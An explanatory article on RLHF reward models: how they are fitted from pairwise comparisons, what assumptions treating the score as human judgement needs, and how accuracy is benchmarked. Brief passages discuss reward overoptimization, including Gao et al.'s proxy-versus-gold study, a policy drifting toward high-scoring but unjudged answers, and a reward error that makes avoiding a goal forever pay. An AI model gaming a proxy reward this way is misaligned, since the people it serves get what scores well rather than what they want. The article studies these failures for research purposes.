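# Reward models as proxies for human preference in reinforcement learning from feedback

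## What is a reward model, and what does it do in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers from the system and mark the better ones. Developers use those comparisons to train a second neural network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score higher, and no person needs to look at its answers during this stage. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as now one of several training stages. Another is reinforcement learning on mathematics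 and code, where a program can check the answers. RLHF covers qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no program can check.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high reward become more probable. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. In one of Lambert's examples, a thermostat, the policy is the rule that turns the heater on or off at each temperature, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, and one complete answer counts as one action. The thermostat's reward can be written in one line of code, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for grading a letter of condolence, so a reward model supplies the reward instead.

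### The training sequence

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to large pretrained language models. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gave it the form that became standard.

The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers by hand. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, and an unchanging copy of it serves as the reference policy, which later training keeps the policy close to.

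The team then sampled between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. (People whose comparisons train a reward model are called raters.) Ranking four answers gives six pairs to train on, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer, which predicts the next word, was replaced by one that outputs a single number. It learned to predict which answer in each pair the raters had ranked higher.

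In the last step, the policy answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters supply only verdicts of the form "A is better than B", while PPO needs a number for A alone. The link between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and it sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

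P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives a value close to 1.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 82 times in 100. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the prediction. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a reward of 12 is meaningless without other answers' scores to compare it with. Chess ratings work the same way, since only the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win. Developers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' handwritten answers averaged zero, and Stiennon, Ouyang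 and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had done the same with human-written summaries.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where A is the answer the rater preferred.

Minimising the average loss over all pairs selects the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose the answer with the score of 2.0, and 1.70 if the rater chose the other. How strongly a pair pushes the score difference equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. This is 0.18 for the choice the model expected and 0.82 for the other, so pairs that the model already predicts well hardly change it.

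Human preferences may not really have this shape, and practitioners have adjusted the formula from early on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. But *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still describes reward models trained on pairs with the basic loss as the standard. Some recent developers use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the preference rankings and helpfulness ratings in the training data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was trained with rule-based checkers for tasks such as logic and code, and with a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable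 answer. That reward model was trained on preference pairs with a logistic loss much like the one above.

### What the policy maximises

With a reward model in hand, one could simply push the policy towards the highest scores. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy and ρ for the reference policy. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

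E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The first term is the expected score, which is the average score the reward model gives the policy's answers over the training prompts. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over the policy's answers, measured in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the policy produces an answer ten times as often as the reference policy would, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.23.

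The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between score and movement, and its effect is larger than it looks. For a given reward model one can work out the ideal solution exactly: the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take the two answers with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 again, and suppose the reference policy produces them equally often. With β at 1, the best policy favours the first by 4.5 to 1, which is the same 82% that the raters' verdicts would show. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to more than three million to one. A preference that nearly one rater in five does not share has become a near certainty in the policy's behaviour. (Adding 10 to every score again changes nothing, since the rescaling cancels it.)

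According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only its style. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty.

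### The proxy and what it stands in for

The policy trains on a number called the proxy reward, which stands in for a standard called the gold reward. When that standard is human judgement, researchers cannot measure the gold reward directly and can only estimate it by asking more people about more answers, which is slow and costly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings with a simulation that later researchers have often copied. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of a human rater. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Scoring an answer with the original model, to get its gold reward, took little computing, so the researchers could compare that score with a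 smaller model's proxy reward throughout optimisation. However, the simulated rater always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as better, whereas human raters disagree and make mistakes. The simulation also measures how one neural network's scores diverge from another's, which may or may not resemble how a network's scores diverge from human preferences.

### Why use a stand-in at all

Having people judge every answer would reflect their preferences more faithfully, but Christiano and colleagues explained in 2017 why developers cannot do this. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person would have to review all of it. They instead asked people about less than 1% of the behaviour and used a reward model learned from those judgments to score the rest.

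Raters in their experiments watched two video clips of one to two seconds each and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. Each comparison took three to five seconds. For the simulated robots, which had tasks such as running or balancing a pole, 700 comparisons per task gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. For the Atari games, the team collected 5,500 comparisons per game while the system played for 50 million time steps, and the results were more mixed. The system matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The team also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons and less than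 an hour of a person's time.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that its method reduces the human interaction needed by a factor of about a thousand. It puts the computing cost of an Atari run at around 25 dollars and the cost of 5,000 labels at around 36 dollars, based on the US minimum wage. Since the two costs were already comparable, further savings on labelling would bring little benefit.

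Training a language model also takes far fewer human comparisons than scored answers, though the difference is less extreme. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the reward model scored 2 million answers in a training run. Their style tasks needed only 5,000 human comparisons, or one for every 400 scored answers, and their summarisation tasks used 60,000, or one for every 33.

### What "fixed" can mean

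The 2017 system kept updating its reward model throughout training. While the policy acted and trained on the latest version of the reward model, people compared new clips of its behaviour, and the system refitted the reward model to their choices. In the Atari runs, it fitted the reward model to only the most recent 3,000 labels so that comparisons of new behaviour carried enough weight. When the researchers instead gathered all the feedback at the start, the results were poor.

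Developers began freezing the reward model later, when they applied RLHF to language models. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training in one version, and in another they collected every label beforehand, which they found much simpler to run. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues moved entirely to sending raters large batches of comparisons and retraining between batches. Developers chose to freeze the reward model, but RLHF does not require it.

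Researchers often call a reward model "fixed" without saying for how long, and the word can mean three things. A reward model that is fixed within a run keeps the same parameters throughout one stretch of policy training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) treats this as the normal case in RLHF, whereas the algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. A reward model that is fixed between runs is reused unchanged in the next run or product. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) comes close to this, since its developers reused the preference data and reward model recipe of an earlier NVIDIA model. A reward model that is fixed permanently would never be updated with new human judgements, however much the policy changed.

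A developer can do one of these without the others. Ouyang and colleagues froze their reward model within each run, but they pointed out that one can collect new comparisons on the best current policy, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new policy. They did this only in part, since most of their comparisons came from the models trained by imitation and some from policies trained with PPO. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA first trained a new variant of an earlier reward model and then trained a policy with it, adding newly collected preference data to the mix. If a frozen reward model fails late in a long experimental run, that is evidence against freezing it for a run of that length, but it does not show whether a fresh reward model before the next run would have been enough.

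## What does it assume to treat the score as human judgement?

If a reward model scores one answer at 2.0 and another at 0.5, developers conclude that people would prefer the first. The conclusion needs six premises:

1. A single number for each answer is enough to put answers in order of preference.
2. The chance that a rater picks one answer over another follows the Bradley–Terry curve.
3. Developers can pool the verdicts of different raters.
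4. A short comparison reveals what the rater values.
5. The network learned the grounds of the verdicts, and not something that merely goes along with them, such as length.
6. The fit holds for kinds of answer that no rater compared.

One can reject any of these assumptions and keep the rest. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind helps mainly with the last two, which concern how well a network fits its data. The others concern people and how developers combine their judgements.

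### One number for each answer

Treating the score as human judgement assumes that if people prefer answer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, because scores always follow that pattern. A group's preferences may not, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, and so predicts an even split on every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model of any form can represent such a cycle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the Bradley–Terry assumption wastes data here, since it could hold only if developers kept one rater's verdicts and dropped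 those of the other two.

It is less clear how often real verdicts form cycles. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether individual people have cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, includes a test in which AI judges' verdicts formed cycles at rates of 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4) and 15.3% (Gemini-2.5). Those figures do not apply to people, and they measure the consistency of each judge, not of a group. The best defence of using a single number is that a policy has to give some answer, and a ranking that breaks a few cycles arbitrarily can still steer it away from answers that nearly everyone dislikes.

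*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that two options can be good in such different ways that a person finds neither better but does not find them equal. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Equal scores would misdescribe this case, because a slight improvement to one of two equal options should settle the choice, and here it would not.

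Reward models are rarely trained on pairs that people find impossible to compare, because developers tend to remove them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, let raters mark two video clips as impossible to compare and then discarded the pair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each answer several scores, one for each value at stake, or an interval instead of a single number. They also concede that scores are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of comparisons would take up enormous space and give almost no guidance on a new choice.

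### The shape of the curve

The Bradley–Terry model makes the testable prediction that odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927, uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function and predicts 91%. These predictions are too close to distinguish with most datasets. Over five 3-to-1 steps, however, the Bradley–Terry model predicts odds of 243 to 1 and Thurstone's predicts about 2,700 to 1, so the choice of function matters most for answers far apart in quality.

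*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that real data often violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. The model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single score can represent them, that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their scores, and that it does not matter who the rater is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating human error as random noise around a true value. People are swayed by how a question is framed and by the first number they hear. These errors push in one direction, so they do not average out.

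The order of the scores is often right even when the assumed curve relating score differences to raters' choices is wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if the random part of a rater's judgement has the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to raters. The distribution need not be the one that Bradley and Terry assumed.

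Treating the score as human judgement assumes that the sizes of the gaps between scores are accurate, because policy training depends on them. With the KL coefficient β at 0.1, an error of 0.5 in the gap between two answers changes the policy's odds of giving one rather than the other by a factor of about 150.

### What comparisons cannot identify

Even if every assumption about the curve held, raters' comparisons would not fully determine the scores. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no prediction, and the constant can differ between prompts. If an answer to a medical question scores 4 and a joke scores 1, that doesn't mean people are happier with the medical answer.

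The constant is harmless when a policy gives one answer per prompt, but not when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every answer below a fixed score.

It also does harm in tasks with many steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a program loses one point for each step it takes before reaching a goal. If every step earns two points more, the program gains a point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Yet comparisons between clips of equal length fit both sets of rewards equally well.

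*ResponseRank* (2025) cites a further condition from classical statistics, that a chain of comparisons must connect any two answers. If nobody has compared an answer in one group with an answer in another, the gap between the two groups' scores is arbitrary too. In RLHF nearly every answer is unique, so the connection has to come from features that answers share.

Strength of preference is also hard to recover, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates it from how often verdicts disagree. If 82% of verdicts favour A over B, the gap between their scores is 1.5. If all of them favour A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the final gap depends on when training stopped and on what other answers the network had to fit.

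Knox and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. Raters who see only outcomes and never make a mistake will always rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10, and no one can tell from these rankings whether it does.

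With several raters, a 50–50 split between two answers can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison per rater cannot separate these cases, but two per rater can under certain conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers. The InstructGPT contractors produced such rankings, but a loss that treats each ranking as separate pairs does not use the fact that one person made all of them.

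### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Developers compare all three pairs equally often. The share of verdicts that each answer wins is then:

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest score, about 0.3 above A, with A about 1.2 above C. It predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, but only 40% do. Unlimited data would not correct this, because no set of three scores reproduces all three percentages.

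Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when each answer can have any score, the fitted scores always rank answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This is because, at the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals the observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate.

An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for answers drawn in any proportions. In this example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. If C is rarer, A comes first, and it leads by about 0.2 when C makes up a tenth of the answers.

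The policy supplies the answers that raters compare, so training it can change how the reward model ranks them. Suppose developers fit a reward model to comparisons of answers from a policy that produces A, B and C equally often. With β at 1, the ideal policy under that reward model produces C only 11% of the time. If the developers collect new comparisons from this new policy and fit the reward model again, A scores higher than B, reversing their earlier order, although no rater has changed their mind. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in general terms, that a reward model depends on the policy that generated its data and developers have to learn it again after the policy changes.

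Paraphrases have a similar effect. If a language model words answer C in ten slightly different ways, B gains ten easy wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers similar to many others, but someone must first decide how to measure similarity.

B is not clearly the wrong winner, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and critics say it therefore favours bland ones. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace split verdicts on a pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. In the example, this puts A first because A wins both of its contests, so a routine data-cleaning step determines whose preference counts.

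### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, including it adds an average of 3.2 points per user. But four in five users prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

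The Borda count does not reflect the 20 points because it depends only on where an answer stands in each rater's own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons. They also argue that the average is not always desirable, because a rule that weights people by how strongly they feel would favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

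Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by lying. In the example with A, B and C, the majority prefers A, but B comes first. If slightly more than a third of that majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6, and A would come first.

One remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. A wide distribution marks an answer whose value depends on something missing from the model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of their model, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure showed that the combined data mixed different criteria, even though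 the model had no labels for them.

They then tested whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so in 25% of cases. The distributional models did so in 31% and 32% of cases when the researchers used the average score. When they used a pessimistic score from the bottom 1% of each distribution, the rates fell to 20% and 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness was about two percentage points below the ordinary model's. The benefit came from caution about disputed answers, which the distributions made possible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of scoring with distributions, so developers who switch to distributions can still represent everything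 they could before.

Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. For the 60% and 40% groups, this would give two rankings, each accurate for its group. Developers could then show users both answers, let them choose a group, or give answer A in 60% of conversations and B in 40%. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort raters by demographics or by their pattern of choices, and others that estimate a personal reward for each user from a few of that user's choices. These methods need records of who made which comparison. Personal rewards could also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

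### Doing without a score

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" (Munos et al.) replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two answers together and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. Because the model doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With enough data, its output for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first answer to the second, regardless of what else the policy produces.

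The policy then trains against an opponent. Each writes an answer, and the policy's reward is the probability that people prefer its answer. In the method's main version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

In the example with the two groups, the Nash policy always gives answer A, however often C appears in the data. For the three raters whose preferences form a cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Munos and colleagues work through a similar cycle in which three types of people are almost equally common. The policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry score produces only one of the answers, and a tiny shift in the population makes it switch to another. The Nash policy keeps giving each answer about a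 third of the time.

Halpern and colleagues report a mathematical guarantee in favour of Nash learning. They assume that each rater gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule, where η measures how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. They then divide the best average value any policy could achieve by the average value the trained policy achieves, and consider the largest ratio consistent with the data. For Nash learning, this ratio is at most about η/2 when η is large, and no method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower one. For a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry score without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and may be much larger.

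A worst case provides little evidence about typical performance, and the experiments are more limited than the theory. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2, judge the summaries. Their best variant beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons, but another variant lost to it in 85%. They say the experiments were not meant to show that either method is superior, since the two relied on different learned models of preference.

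Comparing every answer with every other also takes a lot of computation when there are many answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a design from 2025, the general preference model, which can still represent cycles but needs computation that grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

Nash learning does not remove the dispute over pooling. It gives the majority's favourite, A, to the 40% who like it least.

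### What a comparison expresses

When a rater prefers one clip of behaviour to another, researchers usually assume that the preferred clip contains more reward. Knox and colleagues (2022) doubt this and describe two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so a rater who added up rewards would prefer the first, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

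They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = value of the starting position − (reward collected + value of the final position)

where the value of a position is the most reward one could still collect from it. Driving at the wall has high regret because the final position is so bad.

To test this, the researchers taught people a game in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Since players knew the rewards, the researchers could calculate what each theory predicted. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Regret did better, but neither theory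 predicted individual choices well. The regret theory also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely where they lack expertise.

The same group later found that the usual assumption does less damage than one might expect. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, showed that if people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by summed reward, the network learns how much worse each action is than the best one. Using that quantity as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, provided the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. Errors in the fit break this condition and can lead a program to end its task early or never end it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler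 and much research builds on it.

For a language model that gives one answer and stops, the two theories are equivalent, since the two answers being compared start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. They differ in conversation, where a clarifying question may have little value by itself but lead to a much better answer on the next turn. Developers usually train on each answer as if it were the last. If raters take later turns into account, as the regret theory implies, the score already includes the value of those turns, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. If raters judge only what is in front of them, training gives the policy no incentive to ask the question.

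The conditions under which raters work also matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparisons as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target even when raters express them perfectly. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People form preferences by reasoning with concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, and they do so differently in different contexts. The paper concludes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Reward models can fit this view, because raters who follow written instructions about what makes a good answer are already applying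 a standard, and a network trained on their verdicts estimates how they apply it. But the argument does rule out treating the network's score as a measure of what people want, all things considered.

### Grounds, correlates and unfamiliar answers

Suppose raters always choose the more informative answer, and that answer is also the longer one in every pair. A reward model that scores information and one that scores length will fit the raters' choices equally well. The two models would disagree only on pairs where the longer answer is less informative, and the data contain no such pairs.

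*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format or when to refuse, but not about subtle truthfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any list of surface features would be enough. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for example, one has to compare it with what the field already knows.

Developers can respond by adding pairs that separate the two explanations, such as a padded answer and a concise one with the same content. A network that scores answers by their length would make errors on these pairs, and training would correct it. The method works for correlates that somebody has thought of.

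A network can also misrank pairs that were in its training data. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, when a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted score can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the other. The model uses the same weights for all pairs, so pairs that are numerous or that differ greatly in their features can dominate the fit. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are. Later work extended it to more flexible reward models.

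The remaining assumption is that the reward model's fit extends beyond its data. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three ways it must extend: to answers nobody compared, to prompts nobody tried, and to people nobody asked. Some extension is unavoidable, since a reward model that worked only on compared answers would be useless for training. It is reasonable when the new answers resemble the old. But training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, which can lead to answers unlike any the raters judged. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and new comparisons can cover the kinds of answers it now produces. Neither helps with people nobody asked, because developers would have to recruit different raters to include them.

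## How closely do reward models agree with people?

People who compare the same two answers often disagree, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict one person's choice. An accuracy of 70% may be poor on one dataset and close to the best possible on another, depending on how often the raters agree.

### How often people agree with one another

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four short texts. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of choices, but with their hired raters on 38% when judging how positive a text was and 46% when judging summaries.

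Recent figures also fall well short of full agreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% on Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data, where guessing between two answers gives 50%. It adds that substantial disagreement remains in a newer dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, even after careful filtering. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

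Some of this disagreement is about whether a difference matters. In a test for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. After the researchers left out one person who agreed less with the rest, the other five reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average of 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale.

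The rate at which raters agree with each other gives a range for the best accuracy a reward model could achieve. Suppose two raters from the same pool agree on 63% of pairs. If every pair divides the pool in the same proportion, the split is about three to one, and a reward model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a random rater about 75% of the time. If the raters are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same reward model will match a random rater only 63% of the time. The best possible accuracy is between these two figures, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to determine it.

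Accuracy looks higher when researchers compare a model with the majority of several raters, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model judge matched the majority 72% of the time. A fairer test compared both the judge and one human rater with the remaining raters. In 84% of comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as that person did.

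Raw percentages can also overstate how well a judge agrees with people if it nearly always picks the same side. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports how often AI judges matched the majority of three experts who compared a trained model's answers with a reference model's. GPT-5 matched it 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. Those values imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini.

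Keeping only the pairs on which AI judges are unanimous also raises a dataset's measured agreement with people, although the judges are no better. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used three AI judges to label pairs of corrections. Among pairs on which people reached a consensus, that consensus matched the AI label 77.4% of the time when the AI judges were unanimous and 57.9% of the time when they split.

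### What the benchmarks measure

The simplest test of a reward model uses held-out pairs, which are comparisons kept out of its training data. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. A best-of-n test is closer to actual use. A language model writes n answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and researchers measure the quality of the chosen answers.

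Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six subject areas, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring trained reward model in the paper's comparison.

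| Area | Prompts | How the benchmark decides which answer is correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether an answer is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applies a rubric, then a manual check | 96.7 |
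| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Hand-made questions with several correct answers | 81.2 |

None of these labels records which answer a group of raters preferred. Malik and colleagues chose this design because human preferences are subjective and they wanted to test skills. The Skywork model's average of 84.1 therefore measures how well it picks out answers that pass a check, and this score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other.

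In September, *PoEM* (2026) still reported 84.1 for the Skywork model. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, reached 85.1 in May without human preference labels. In their system, GPT-5 writes a list of criteria for each prompt, a smaller language model grades answers against the list, and programs check requirements such as length. On the older benchmark RM-Bench, the highest average listed in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) is 96.0, for a version of the same Skywork model trained on more data.

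Reward models score lower when the labels are human preferences. PPE, a benchmark from 2024, has one part with human preferences and another with checked answers. Wang and colleagues list three older reward models that score between 59.6 and 62.8 on the human preference part. These scores don't separate the models' errors from disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), some preferences are inherently ill-defined, even when annotators follow a structured procedure.

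Reward models can also do well on a benchmark because their training data resemble it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes an earlier Skywork model whose developers removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because they have to choose among four answers instead of two.

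### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to its performance when it only has to pick from a list of answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between the score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the chosen answers. *Cheems* (2025), which tested 26 reward models, found that a benchmark with human labels predicted best-of-32 results better than versions labelled by GPT-4o. Benchmarks predict best-of-n results much less well when the answers must suit individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.09 for two existing benchmarks and 0.26 for its own.

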